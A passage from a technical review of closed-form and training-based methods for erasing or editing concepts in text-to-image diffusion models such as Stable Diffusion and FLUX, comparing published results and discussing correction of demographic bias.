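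In the toy example with p preserved, Πc is (0.64, −0.48) and its squared length is 0.64. The new weights are (1, −0.75), as with UCE, and r again overshoots to 1.25. If r is also preserved, Πc is zero. UCE then returns a compromise, while double projection leaves the model unchanged because no edit is permitted.

For long lists of preserved concepts, Zhang and colleagues compromise by protecting only the k strongest directions among the preserved embeddings and letting the edit change the weaker ones. They prove that a preserved concept can then move by at most an amount proportional to the strength of the strongest unprotected direction.

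On Stable Diffusion 1.4, they gave both methods the same replacement for each object, such as "temple" for "church". A classifier judged the objects, and CLIP judged the styles of five painters. The losses are in percentage points, averaged over the edits:

| | Unedited | UCE | Double projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased object still recognised | 85.9% | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy lost on the other objects | – | 6.7 | 2.4 |
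| Erased style still recognised | 79.5% | 14.5% | 11.7% |
| Accuracy lost on the other styles | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Two objects account for most of UCE's weaker erasure. After the edit, the classifier still recognised golf balls in 56% of pictures and cassette players in 12%. Zhang and colleagues traced this to UCE's released code, which edits only the last token. Replacing "ball" with "sphere" makes the model draw something like a "golf sphere", which looks like a golf ball. When they edited every token, the figure for cassette players fell from 12% to 2%. (Their text attaches these numbers to the golf ball, but the starting values are the cassette player's.)

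Without those two objects, the difference in erasure is negligible, at 1.3% for UCE and 0.8% for double projection. The gap in preservation remains, at 5.0 points for UCE and 1.9 for double projection. The new method's advantage is therefore in protection. It comes from the second projection, because the first selects among replacements and each object had only one.

The result also differs from the earlier one, in which UCE slightly improved the other objects. Zhang and colleagues merged similar labels, such as "cassette player" and "tape player", and used their own replacements, so the two results are not directly comparable.

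Even double projection loses 2.4 points on concepts that the formula should leave untouched. The formula protects only the exact embeddings on the list, but the embedding of "church" changes with its position in the prompt and the words before it. A list entry for "church" therefore protects "an image of a church" only approximately, and UCE has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem on FLUX by editing the stored token vectors, which do not yet depend on the surrounding words.

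### What to put on the list

Gandikota and colleagues favour long lists of concepts to preserve. They erased ten random artists while preserving different numbers of others, then compared pictures in the styles of artists on neither list. When they preserved 500 or more artists, those pictures hardly changed.

Protecting concepts exactly leaves less room for editing as the list of protected concepts grows. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts the directions that remain free for editing as 768 minus the number of independent preserved embeddings, so a list of 768 independent concepts leaves none. An editing method can treat the weakest directions as free anyway, but then the preserved concepts start to change. In the paper's comparison pictures, a method of this kind preserved other concepts well with a short list and visibly worse with longer ones.

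SPEED's answer is to shorten the list by calculation:

1. Compute the edit with no protection at all.
2. Measure how far it moves each candidate, ‖(W′ − W)p‖².
3. Keep only the candidates that move more than average.

The method then adds slightly varied copies of the remaining embeddings to protect a region around each concept. It also keeps the outputs for the start marker and the empty prompt unchanged, because every generation uses both. The program normally compares each step's result with what the model would produce from an empty prompt.

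Li and colleagues tested these parts by erasing Van Gogh and measuring how much pictures in the style of four other painters changed. Their FID measures the distance from the unedited model's own pictures, so it is zero before any edit and cannot be compared with the values in the artist test. With the two fixed outputs in place, filtering the list lowered the FID from 48 to 38, and adding the varied copies lowered it to 29.

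The two recommendations suit different formulas. UCE's list is only a soft constraint on the solution, so adding entries mainly strengthens that constraint. The test of long lists involved only ten erasures. In a method with exact protection, listing a concept that the edit would not have harmed uses up a direction without any benefit.

Zhang and colleagues also prefer a short list of closely related concepts, citing Bui and colleagues' finding that an edit mostly damages concepts close to its target. An advantage of SPEED's filter is that it doesn't rely on people to judge which concepts are related. Few people would think to protect lemons before erasing Pikachu, but if the two embeddings overlap, the calculation will show it. Someone who wants blue roses could run the same check on a few hundred flowers, fruits and red objects, then preserve the ones the edit shifts most.

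### Many edits in one calculation

SPEED can also erase many concepts at once. Li and colleagues compared it with four other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing 10, 50 or 100 celebrities and using face-recognition software to check 100 others. The other methods included ConAbl, which fine-tunes the model; RECE, which is closed-form like SPEED; and MACE, from 2024, which combines closed-form edits with training.

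| Method | Others recognised, 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased | Erased recognised, 100 erased | CLIP-Score on ordinary captions, 100 erased | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 26.5 | – |
| ConAbl | 78% | 75% | 59% | 43% | 14.9 | 150 min |
| UCE | 71% | 32% | 21% | 0% | 13.5 | 2 s |
| RECE | 67% | 20% | 24% | 2% | 12.1 | 11 s |
| MACE | 88% | 84% | 80% | 5% | 24.8 | 29 min |
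| SPEED | 89% | 88% | 86% | 6% | 26.2 | 5 s |

UCE's perfect score on the erased celebrities means little, because by then the model could hardly draw anything described in a caption. Readers need a preservation score to interpret an erasure success rate.

The collapse at 100 celebrities also conflicts with UCE's own test, in which erasing 100 artists did little damage to the model. The unmatched FID scales cannot explain this, since the CLIP-Score halved in the celebrity test but fell by only about 4% in the artist test. A likely reason is that UCE's test preserved 900 other artists. Celebrities may also be harder to erase because their names all lead to realistic faces. 100 erased concepts is therefore not a safe limit for UCE in general.

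On this evidence, SPEED and MACE are the best options for erasing a large batch of concepts. They erase about equally well, but SPEED preserves other concepts somewhat better and takes seconds, while MACE takes half an hour. UCE is still reasonable for a handful of distinct concepts, and its formula is the simplest to implement.

Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, aim to edit more concepts, up to 1,000. Their method, EMCID, first searches for a good target for each concept separately, using both the text encoding and the diffusion model's noise predictions. It then writes all the targets into several layers with a closed-form formula. The search takes more work per concept than copying a target from a replacement prompt. In Gu and colleagues' test, the edits also spread widely to other concepts.

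Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, report that closed-form erasure is less effective on SD-XL than on the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method, SPACE, repeats a closed-form update that also pushes most of the cross-attention weights to zero, which concentrates the edit in fewer dimensions. It erases concepts more reliably than edits that leave the matrices dense, including against prompts designed to bring the concept back. With 80% to 90% of these weights at zero, the modified matrices also take up 70% less storage.

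Nearly all these tests concern erasure, in which many concepts share one neutral replacement. Changing 100 defaults differs because each default has its own target and each edit should also affect related prompts. Adding those prompts to the edits, as in the toy example, uses up dimensions just as preserving concepts does.

### One edit after another

Edit requests often arrive over months, and the obvious way to handle a new one is to edit the already edited model. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* tests this by erasing 100 celebrities, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It uses a vision-language model to identify the person in each picture. FID again measures the distance from the unedited model's pictures.

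| Method | Erased recognised | Others recognised | CLIP-Score on ordinary captions | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.5 | 0 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.2 | 241 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.1 | 107 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0% | 0.3% | 25.3 | 48 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.2 | 46 |

SPEED does much worse here than when it erases 100 celebrities together, which gave an FID of 45 and a CLIP-Score of 26.2. Sculpting Memory, a fine-tuning method designed for successive requests, keeps ordinary scenes fairly intact but loses almost every celebrity it should have kept, which testing only on ordinary captions would not reveal.

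The paper's explanation starts from the form of a single edit, ΔWᵢ = αᵢβᵢᵀ. The vector βᵢ determines how strongly a prompt x triggers edit i, and αᵢ is the direction in which the edit then pushes the output. After N edits, the squared distance that x has moved is:

‖Σᵢ ΔWᵢx‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (βᵢ·x)(αᵢ·αⱼ)(βⱼ·x)

For 100 edits, this sum has 100 terms in which i and j are equal and 9,900 that combine two different edits. The 9,900 terms vanish if the edits push in unrelated directions, but can outweigh the other 100 if the directions are similar. Erasures in particular can add up because they all redirect to the same word, here "person". Each edit slightly changes how the model handles that word, and the combined change affects prompts about people.

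CEASE, the paper's own method, modifies SPEED in two ways. It holds the output for the replacement word fixed, and when past edits noticeably affect the new target, it removes the main directions of those edits from the new update. Most of the benefit comes from the first change, which lowers the FID from 107 to 49 on its own. Adding the second lowers it to 46. Anyone who makes repeated erasures with a preserved list can copy the first change, the easier of the two, by adding the replacement word to the list.

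The theory doesn't explain why UCE's pictures were far worse than CEASE's, even though UCE had slightly less measured interference on ordinary captions. CEASE also preserves other concepts better than SPEED but erases less thoroughly. In the test with 100 objects and characters, a classifier still recognised 11.8% of the erased ones with CEASE and 5.7% with SPEED. It recognised 71.0% of the preserved ones with CEASE and 66.2% with SPEED. For 100 artistic styles, the paper claims that CEASE's FID is 73% lower than that of the strongest earlier method, but the comparison is with SPEED. Sculpting Memory had a lower FID than CEASE, at 43 against 50, although it damaged the preserved styles more.

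If the original weights are still available, it is often simpler to keep a record of all requests and, when a new one arrives, recompute every edit from those weights in a single calculation. This takes five seconds per hundred concepts, and SPEED's two results suggest that it avoids most of the damage. Successive editing is necessary only when the original weights are missing or the model has since changed in other ways.

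Longer sequences of edits are largely untested. CEASE's tests stop at 100 edits, all on Stable Diffusion models. *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a training-based method that chooses the nearest safe replacement for each concept and rehearses the concepts closest to it. The method stayed stable over ten removals, but according to the paper, a deployed model may need hundreds or thousands over its lifetime.

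### Adjusting the values during generation

Another way to limit accumulated damage is to leave the weights unchanged. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) propose CARE in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, which intervenes in the cross-attention layers during generation. CARE builds on AdaVD, which compares each token's value vector with that of the unwanted concept and, if the two are similar enough, subtracts the component they share.

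The trouble with a plain subtraction is that the value vector for Snoopy also contains features common to other cartoon characters. CARE therefore records the value vectors of M concepts to keep, stacks them as the rows of a matrix B, and replaces the unwanted vector t with:

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

CARE shrinks the directions that the kept concepts use heavily, so the subtraction mostly affects what is peculiar to Snoopy. Smaller values of γ protect the kept concepts more. When γ is very large, d points the same way as t, and CARE reduces to AdaVD.

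When CARE erased Snoopy, the FID for Mickey Mouse pictures was 4.4, compared with 5.7 for AdaVD. SPEED's was 23.4 in a very similar test by Li and colleagues. The settings differed slightly, but a fine-tuning method included in both tests scored 37 and 38, so the gap is probably real. It is also plausible because the similarity check can leave most prompts almost untouched, while an edited matrix processes every prompt. Erasing several characters was harder. When CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, Mickey's CLIP-Score fell only to 22.6 from 26.6, while AdaVD lowered it to 19.9.

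This approach suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, where it can switch a concept off or on without producing new weights. It offers little protection once the weights are public, since anyone can run them without the extra step. CARE can also only remove things, so it could take the red out of a rose but couldn't make the rose blue.

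## Editing newer models that have no separate cross-attention

The closed-form edits described so far rely on Stable Diffusion 1.x running its text encoder once per picture and feeding the same token embeddings to every cross-attention layer. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of similar blocks that processes the picture as a sequence of patches. The text passes through the same blocks as the patches, so its embeddings change from one block to the next.

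### Text and image in one attention layer

In the older cross-attention layers, only the image has queries, so the image draws on the text and the text draws on nothing. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, point out that neither of the two kinds of block in FLUX contains such a layer. Each block computes queries, keys and values for both text and image and joins them:

Q = [Q_text; Q_image],  K = [K_text; K_image],  V = [V_text; V_image]

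The attention map and the output then follow the same formulas as before, M = softmax(QKᵀ / √m) and O = MV. But "roses" now has its own query, so its output mixes in values from the other words and from the patches of the half-finished picture. This output feeds into the next block. From the second block onwards, the vector for "roses" therefore depends on the picture, which changes with the seed and the denoising step.

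Even the first block is not quite constant across steps. As Kumar and colleagues describe, both models also compress the whole prompt into a single pooled vector, add it to a vector for the current noise level, and use the sum to adjust the activations throughout the network.

TIME and UCE need a fixed list of embeddings from which to compute an edit. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, "roses" has one embedding in a given prompt, but in the tenth block of FLUX it has a different vector at each of 28 steps for every seed, or 672 vectors for 24 seeds. An edit computed from one of these vectors affects the others only to the extent that they overlap with it. An editor could record many of them and fit the new matrix to them all, but would have to generate pictures first instead of computing the edit from two short prompts. In FLUX's later blocks, text and image also share weight matrices, so changing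 the matrix that computes the keys for "roses" would also change the keys for the petals in the image.

Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, conclude that UCE cannot edit the inner blocks, because attention there depends on the output of earlier blocks, not directly on the prompt. But Kumar and colleagues report that applying UCE to the attention keys and values of both models removed most objects.

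The spread formula may explain how both can be right. An edit computed from the wrong vectors still acts on the right ones to the extent that they overlap, so it can suppress an object. But the formula no longer predicts which other prompts will change. The side effects were considerable. After UCE removed one object from FLUX, a vision model recognised the other objects in 82% of pictures, down from 95%.

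### Editing the text before the first block

In the solution for TIME, the 32 new matrices have the same effect as multiplying every token embedding by a single matrix T. This suggests editing FLUX at W_in, the single linear layer that converts all the token embeddings to the transformer's width before the first block. Replacing W_in with W_in T gives every block the input it would have received if the embeddings had been multiplied by T. The inputs to W_in depend only on the prompt, so the formula applies again. The pooled vector enters through a separate layer, which needs its own edit.

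Grebe and colleagues use UCE on these two layers, following a suggestion from UCE's developers. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed double projection, edit the embedding layers of FLUX's text encoders instead. They erased ten kinds of object one at a time and had an image classifier look for the erased object:

| Erased object | Unedited | UCE | Double projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 39% | 0% | 0% |
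| Chain saw | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Church | 99% | 63% | 12% |
| Gas pump | 100% | 73% | 0% |
| Tench (a fish) | 89% | 6% | 0% |
| Garbage truck | 98% | 21% | 0% |
| English springer | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Golf ball | 100% | 76% | 1% |
| Parachute | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| French horn | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 90.6% | 23.9% | 1.3% |

The paper gives the last average as 1.0%, but its figures for the ten objects average 1.3%. Accuracy on the nine other objects fell by an average of 2.2 percentage points with UCE and 0.6 with double projection. The paper's text gives UCE's loss as 23.9%, but that is UCE's average for the erased objects.

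UCE removed five of the objects completely, but the classifier still recognised churches, gas pumps and golf balls in more than 60% of pictures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a direct linear projection may not capture the geometry of FLUX's generation process. But double projection is also a linear edit, and it removed nearly everything from the same layers, so the cause is more likely to be how UCE computes its edit. UCE changes only the last token, which could explain the result for "golf ball", as it did in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but not for "church", which is a single word.

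Double projection protected other objects better on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it lost 2.4 points on them. One would expect this from an edit made before neighbouring words affect the embeddings.

The T5 encoder makes it harder to guess which words an edit will affect. When Fan and colleagues looked for the words closest to "nude" in T5's vocabulary, the first three were "lean", "deer" and "girl". They conclude that T5's embeddings are a poor guide to related meanings, and use a language model to choose the concepts to preserve. But in a closed-form edit, overlap between embeddings still determines which words shift, even when their meanings are unrelated. For an edit to W_in, it is therefore safer to calculate which words shift than to rely on a list of related words, which could miss some of them.

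Grebe and colleagues could not apply UCE to Stable Diffusion 3.5, because the model combines its T5 and CLIP embeddings before the projection, whereas FLUX sends them to separate layers. The obstacle is probably practical, since the next method edits that projection.

### BLOCK

Kumar and colleagues call the layer between the text encoder and the image network a bottleneck, because all the information from the prompt has to pass through it. Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a transcoder, a small network that imitates the original layer but builds each output from a few separate features. The aim is for each feature to represent one recognisable thing, so that an editor can switch off a concept without touching the rest. The steps are:

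1. Run many prompts through the text encoder and record what the original layer receives, x, and what it puts out, y. The main training set has 17,600 prompts, covering 20 objects in ten styles and in no particular style. This step requires no image generation.
2. Train the transcoder to reproduce y from x. It computes z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) and ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec. The vector z has 16 times as many entries as x, but TopK keeps only the 32 largest and sets the others to zero. Each token's output is then a weighted sum of 32 columns of W_dec, plus a constant.
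3. Put the transcoder in place of the original layer. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the layer that processes the pooled vector needs a transcoder too.
4. Run the unwanted concept through the transcoder and note which features are active.
5. Pair each of these features with one that is active for the empty token, and overwrite its column of W_dec.

Suppose a feature has strength 2.0 for "cat", and its partner has strength 0.5 for the empty token. BLOCK replaces the first feature's column with a quarter (0.5/2.0) of the partner's column. When "cat" then activates the feature at 2.0, the feature contributes half the partner's column, just as the partner does for the empty token. After BLOCK does this for all 32 features, the word "cat" produces nearly the same output as no word.

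The result is exact only at the strengths recorded in step 4, which can differ in another sentence. BLOCK also overwrites every feature that the concept activates, so if "dog" shares some of those features, the output for "dog" changes too. Preserving other concepts therefore depends on how well the transcoder has separated them from the edited one.

In the tests on objects, the first figure in each cell is the share of pictures from which the erased object was missing, and the second is the share in which the vision model recognised the other objects:

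| Model | LocoEdit | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% / 86% | 84% / 82% | 68% / 93% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 36% / 91% | 87% / 82% | 93% / 97% |
| Infinity-2B | 86% / 68% | 72% / 69% | 91% / 85% |
| Infinity-8B | 89% / 71% | 75% / 69% | 90% / 96% |

BLOCK preserves other objects best on all four models. It also removes the most, except on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where UCE removes considerably more. The Infinity models still have separate cross-attention, so the change in architecture cannot explain BLOCK's advantage on them.

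BLOCK is also the only one of the three with a clear effect on styles in FLUX. Before the edit, the vision model failed to detect the named style in 68% of pictures, because FLUX often doesn't produce the requested style. After the edit, this share rose to 89%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it rose from 38% to 70%.

Some of this success depends on the concept being in the training prompts. When Kumar and colleagues trained a transcoder for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on only five of the ten styles, it removed those five in 71% of pictures and the other five in 53%. The unedited model scores 38% across all ten styles, so the effect on the five untrained styles was roughly half as large as on the trained ones.

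BLOCK has an advantage when requests arrive one at a time. Each request redirects another set of features, so according to Kumar and colleagues, ten removals in sequence give the same model as ten at once. They removed up to ten styles and gave each method a single score for removal and preservation combined. BLOCK's score declined gradually, while the scores of UCE and LocoEdit fell sharply when each edit started from the already edited weights. UCE and LocoEdit did better when they made all the edits in one calculation, which supports the earlier advice to keep the original weights and recompute. BLOCK still scored higher in that comparison, and its lead grew with the number of styles.

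The transcoder takes about 90 minutes to train for FLUX and 100 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, after which each removal takes about a second. It also adds roughly half a second to the generation of each picture, while UCE and LocoEdit add no time. For a single edit, changing the embedding layers takes much less time.

### Training or steering the flow

At each step, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 predict a velocity, the direction in which the noisy picture should move to become a clean one. A second group of methods works on this prediction and does not need fixed text embeddings.

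GEM, from Grebe and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trains a small set of added weights in the original. Write v for the trained model's velocity on an unwanted prompt such as "Albert Einstein", v_unwanted for the teacher's velocity on the same prompt, and v_safe for the teacher's velocity on a replacement such as "a person". The loss is:

L = max(0, ‖v − v_safe‖ − η‖v − v_unwanted‖)

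The first term pulls the prediction towards the replacement, and the second pushes it away from the original concept. With η = 0, the loss reaches zero only when the model matches the safe prediction exactly, whereas with η = 1 the prediction only has to be closer to the safe one than to the unwanted one. GEM trains on only the first five or ten of the 28 steps, when the overall content takes shape.

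Grebe and colleagues compared GEM on FLUX with UCE in the two text layers. They generated 100 pictures per concept and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash identify the person or character. The retention figures are averages over three other celebrities or characters:

| Erased | UCE: still recognised | UCE: others retained | GEM: still recognised | GEM: others retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 0% | 77% | 1% | 83% |
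| Angela Merkel | 0% | 73% | 0% | 75% |
| Stitch | 0% | 95% | 0% | 93% |
| Son Goku | 1% | 95% | 1% | 77% |

UCE took 12 or 13 seconds per edit, and GEM took 83 seconds. UCE ran without a list of concepts to preserve in this test, so its retention could probably improve with one.

The difference between UCE and GEM was large for broad concepts. On simple prompts for a naked person, the unedited model produced explicit pictures 77% of the time. UCE lowered this to 73% and GEM to 10%. For gore, UCE halved the rate from 100% and GEM reduced it to zero. This is probably because UCE redirects a particular piece of text, and many different words can lead to nudity or gore, while prompts for Stitch nearly always use his name.

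"UCE on FLUX" does not always mean the same edit, however. In results from EraseAnything, the predecessor of EraseAnything++, UCE reduced the exposed body parts detected in one set of pictures from 605 to 173. It also harmed ordinary pictures, raising their FID from 21 to 31. Grebe and colleagues' version had little of either effect. Readers therefore need to check which layers a paper edited before comparing its UCE results with another's.

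EraseAnything++ also trains added weights. The training moves the model's predicted velocity for the unwanted concept towards and past its prediction for an empty prompt, and penalises attention to the concept's tokens. It also limits how much each update may harm other concepts. Fan and colleagues had first tried setting attention to the concept's tokens to zero. This worked for simple prompts, but misspellings such as "soccerrs" and "Nikke" brought the concept back.

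*Differential Vector Erasure* (DVE; Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) corrects the velocity while FLUX generates the picture, without changing the model's weights. At each step, DVE computes velocities for the user's prompt, the unwanted concept and a safe replacement. It subtracts the unwanted concept's velocity from the replacement's to get a direction leading away from the concept. If the velocity for the user's prompt points strongly enough against that direction, DVE adds a correction along it.

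With DVE, a classifier recognised erased objects in 3.3% of pictures, down from 88.3%, and its accuracy on the other objects fell only from 88.3% to 86.3%. Without the condition on when to correct, DVE suppressed nudity even more thoroughly, but ordinary pictures deteriorated badly. The two extra predictions raise the time per picture from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds. Correcting only the first eight steps reduces this to 8.6 seconds, with somewhat weaker suppression.

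A closed-form edit to the text layers, preferably with double projection, is a reasonable first choice for a named character or an ordinary object in FLUX. Training takes minutes longer, but is worthwhile for a concept that many different words can evoke. DVE, like CARE, suits someone who controls the servers and can accept slower generation.

### Where concepts enter a diffusion transformer

Zarei and colleagues searched FLUX, PixArt-α and SANA, three diffusion transformers, for the blocks that matter for a concept. Only FLUX mixes text and image as described above. The other two bring in the prompt through cross-attention, so some diffusion transformers may still allow an edit like TIME's.

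LocoGen tests windows of neighbouring layers one after another. Zarei and colleagues instead measure how much each word adds to the image in every block. For word j, image patch i and attention head h, the contribution is:

cont(i, j) = ‖Σ_h a_h(i, j) · v_h(j) · W_h‖

Here a_h is the attention weight, v_h is the word's value vector, and W_h is the head's output matrix. The method averages this contribution over patches, prompts and seeds, then selects the blocks with the highest totals. A large contribution does not prove that a block controls the concept, so the method then tests the selected blocks by withholding the concept from them. In FLUX this requires two runs, one with "the Batman walking through a desert" and one with "a character walking through a desert". In the selected blocks, the text vectors from the second run replace those from the first.

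The number of blocks needed varied with the model and the concept. Concepts were concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, withholding the text from the top blocks removed trademarked characters, landmarks and celebrities much more effectively than animals.

The number of blocks needed also varied by artist. PixArt-α has 28 blocks, and withholding the style from four of them was enough for about 80% of the artists tested, but Picasso typically required six to eight and Van Gogh about 12. Editing a fixed number of blocks will therefore change too few for some concepts and more than necessary for others.

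Measuring contributions is much faster than trying every window of neighbouring blocks, but not quite as effective. With six blocks in PixArt-α, the best window lowered a style-similarity score by 0.081, while the blocks chosen by measuring contributions lowered it by 0.070.

Given these findings, LocoEdit's weak results on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are little evidence of how well editing works in layers chosen for a particular concept. To adapt LocoEdit to these models, Kumar and colleagues used 100 ordinary captions and set the keys and values to zero in three neighbouring layers at a time. They chose the three layers where this lowered the CLIP-Score most, which were layers 1 to 3 in FLUX and 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. This search identifies the layers where text matters in general rather than those where a particular concept enters.

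Zarei and colleagues tested edits only by fine-tuning PixArt-α, which still has cross-attention. It remains open whether training only the located blocks would preserve other content equally well in FLUX.

### From removing a concept to choosing a default

Nearly all these experiments remove something. The exception is from Zarei and colleagues, who also use fine-tuning to teach PixArt-α a new subject, such as a particular dog, from a few photographs. None of the experiments changes a default to a chosen alternative, such as making FLUX draw blue roses when the prompt mentions only roses. Erasing churches does not show that a method can make such a change, because an erasure succeeds whatever appears in the church's place.

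Several of the methods could be tried on this task, since they already accept a replacement. For UCE, double projection or GEM, the editor would use "a pack of roses" as the text to change and "a pack of blue roses" as its replacement. In GEM, η = 0 would fit the task best, because the model should match the new result and not merely avoid the old one. DVE looks less suitable because it responds to the direction in which the picture is developing, so it would probably turn roses blue even when the prompt explicitly asks for red ones. BLOCK would need a target other than the empty token, and its features would have to separate a rose's colour from the rest of the flower.

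The text layers are the most promising place to start. The default colour of roses, like Stitch, depends on a particular word, and the closed-form edits handled such cases well. An editor would still have to measure efficacy, generality and specificity on the newer model, because TIME's scores come from a model that has a different encoder and uses the text differently.

Outsiders do not have the weights of closed commercial generators such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, so they cannot replace a text layer, withhold a concept from selected blocks or calculate which words an edit would shift. They can still send prompts and count how often a default appears, as Dai and colleagues did. But if a default changes from one month to the next, they cannot tell from the pictures alone whether the company edited the model, retrained it or began rewriting prompts before passing them to the model.

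## Correcting demographic bias

When an image service draws nearly every chief executive as a man, the cause may be the model's weights or a step before the model runs. Many commercial services first have a language model rewrite each prompt, usually to add detail. Users typically cannot turn this step off, and the web interfaces don't show them the rewritten prompt. Editing the weights helps only if they cause the bias, so the first step is to find out whether they do.

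### The hidden rewriting step

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited how DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 rewrite prompts. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", and submitted each one in English without naming a place and in 31 combinations of language and place. These services return the rewritten prompt to programmers, so the team could compare the texts directly.

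The rewriters changed the prompt least when the place was the United States. For some other places, they inserted the same few words whatever the subject. At least one of ten typical words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet", appeared in 77% to 96% of the rewritten Swiss and Nordic prompts. The rewriters added snow-dusted buildings and a flag motif to "A lawyer in Finland", and the Sydney Opera House and a koala to a prompt about an Australian opposition politician.

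To test whether GPT Image's prompt rewriting affects the pictures, the team gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open models that don't rewrite prompts, SD-XL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. Kangaroos and the outback became typical of the Australian pictures only with the rewritten prompts. For India, the open models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, so some of that stereotype was in their weights. The test used one rewriter and covered four English-speaking countries, plus a smaller Swiss case. It concerned culture, not the sex of people in particular jobs.

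Rewriting a prompt can also specify sex and ethnicity. In the audit's examples, Imagen 4 turned "a couple" into a man and a woman on a beach, and DALL-E 3 turned "a family" into an East Asian mother, a white father and three children of other ethnicities. A weight edit cannot correct this, because these details are explicit in the prompt that reaches the model, and a good edit leaves explicit requests alone. The people who run the service have to change the rewriter's instructions instead.

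In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) examined 3,200 pictures generated by Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Over 96% of the people in both models' pictures were white, while Gemini produced more women and GPT Image more men. Because Balestri examined only the finished pictures, either the weights or the prompt rewriting could explain these results. Someone with the weights can find out which by running the model on the user's original prompt. If the imbalance remains, an edit may help.

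### Why the edit has to be partial

An edit that makes roses blue succeeds if every picture shows blue roses. An edit that corrects gender bias in pictures of CEOs has to be judged by the share of men and women over many pictures, because any single picture may show either. Using "A female CEO" as the destination prompt at full strength would only replace one default with another, so the edit has to be applied at partial strength.

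A fixed change to the weights can produce a mixture of men and women because the starting noise differs from seed to seed. After the edit, "CEO" has the same keys and values for every seed, but some noise develops into a woman more readily than other noise. In the toy edit, petals turned blue once their blueness passed 0.5. As a simplification, suppose that each seed has its own threshold. A partial edit then passes the thresholds of some seeds and not others. If most of the thresholds lie close together, a slightly stronger edit flips nearly all the pictures at once, and an even split is hard to reach.

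### TIME: a separate strength for each profession

Orgad and colleagues applied TIME to 35 professions, using destination prompts that specified the less common sex, such as "A male nurse". For each profession, they searched for the λ at which a prompt like "A photo of a nurse" produced roughly equal numbers of men and women. The values ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks, because a strongly skewed profession generally needs a stronger edit, which means a smaller λ.

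They then tested each edited model on five other prompts, such as "A nurse laughing". If F is the percentage of female figures, the imbalance is:

Δ = |F − 50| / 50

It is 0 for equal numbers and 1 when all the figures are of one sex. The average over the 35 professions fell from 0.57 to 0.28, but individual results varied widely:

| Profession | Female before | Female after |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 2% | 50% |
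| Housekeeper | 99% | 56% |
| CEO | 4% | 35% |
| Lawyer | 29% | 62% |
| Teacher | 85% | 35% |
| Construction worker | 2% | 11% |
| Nurse | 100% | 92% |

The edit overshot the target for teachers and lawyers but hardly changed the results for nurses and construction workers. This is probably partly because the search balanced the gender ratio for one prompt wording, while the test used five others. The unedited model, for example, produced 36% women for "A painting of a baker" and 76% for "a baker in the workplace".

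Editing also increased the imbalance in some professions that needed little correction. Eight of the 35 started with an imbalance of 0.2 or less, and five of these (clerk, cook, counselor, designer and supervisor) ended above 0.2. It is better to measure the imbalance first and leave such professions out of the edit.

An average score of zero is also unrealistic. Each imbalance estimate used 40 images, from five prompts and eight seeds, and a model that drew men and women with equal probability would rarely produce exactly 20 of each. With n images, its average score would be about √(2/(πn)), or 0.13 here. Orgad and colleagues also inserted "male" or "female" at random into the unedited model's prompts, and this scored 0.14, close to what chance predicts. TIME removed about two thirds of the imbalance above the chance level.

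The more serious problem is that the 0.28 comes from 35 separately edited models, one per profession, whereas a service needs one model that handles them all. When Orgad and colleagues made all the edits together, the imbalance fell only to 0.48. They had to use a single λ for every profession, which explains some of the smaller improvement, but the edits also affected one another. Editing software developers towards women produced more female chief executives, and the effect tended to be stronger between professions with the same stereotype. The spread formula predicts this when embeddings overlap. Each edit towards women pushes other professions in the same direction, so a strength that suits one profession alone is too high when the edits are combined.

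### UCE: generate, measure, adjust and freeze

Gandikota and colleagues deal with this interference by measuring the model repeatedly while they edit it. For a profession with embedding c, they set UCE's target by adding or subtracting the embeddings of attributes a₁ to a_p:

v* = W(c + α₁a₁ + … + α_p a_p)

For sex, the attributes are "male" and "female". The method finds the weights α in a loop:

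1. Generate pictures for every profession still on the edit list, and have CLIP classify them.
2. Set each α in proportion to the gap between the desired share and the current one. If 6% of chief executives are women and the target is 50%, "female" gets a positive weight and "male" an equal negative one.
3. Compute new key and value matrices with UCE's closed formula, then return to step 1.
4. Once a profession is within five percentage points of its target, move it from the edit list to the list of preserved concepts.

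Step 2 of the published pseudocode subtracts the desired share from the current one, which pushes the model the wrong way if the step size is positive.

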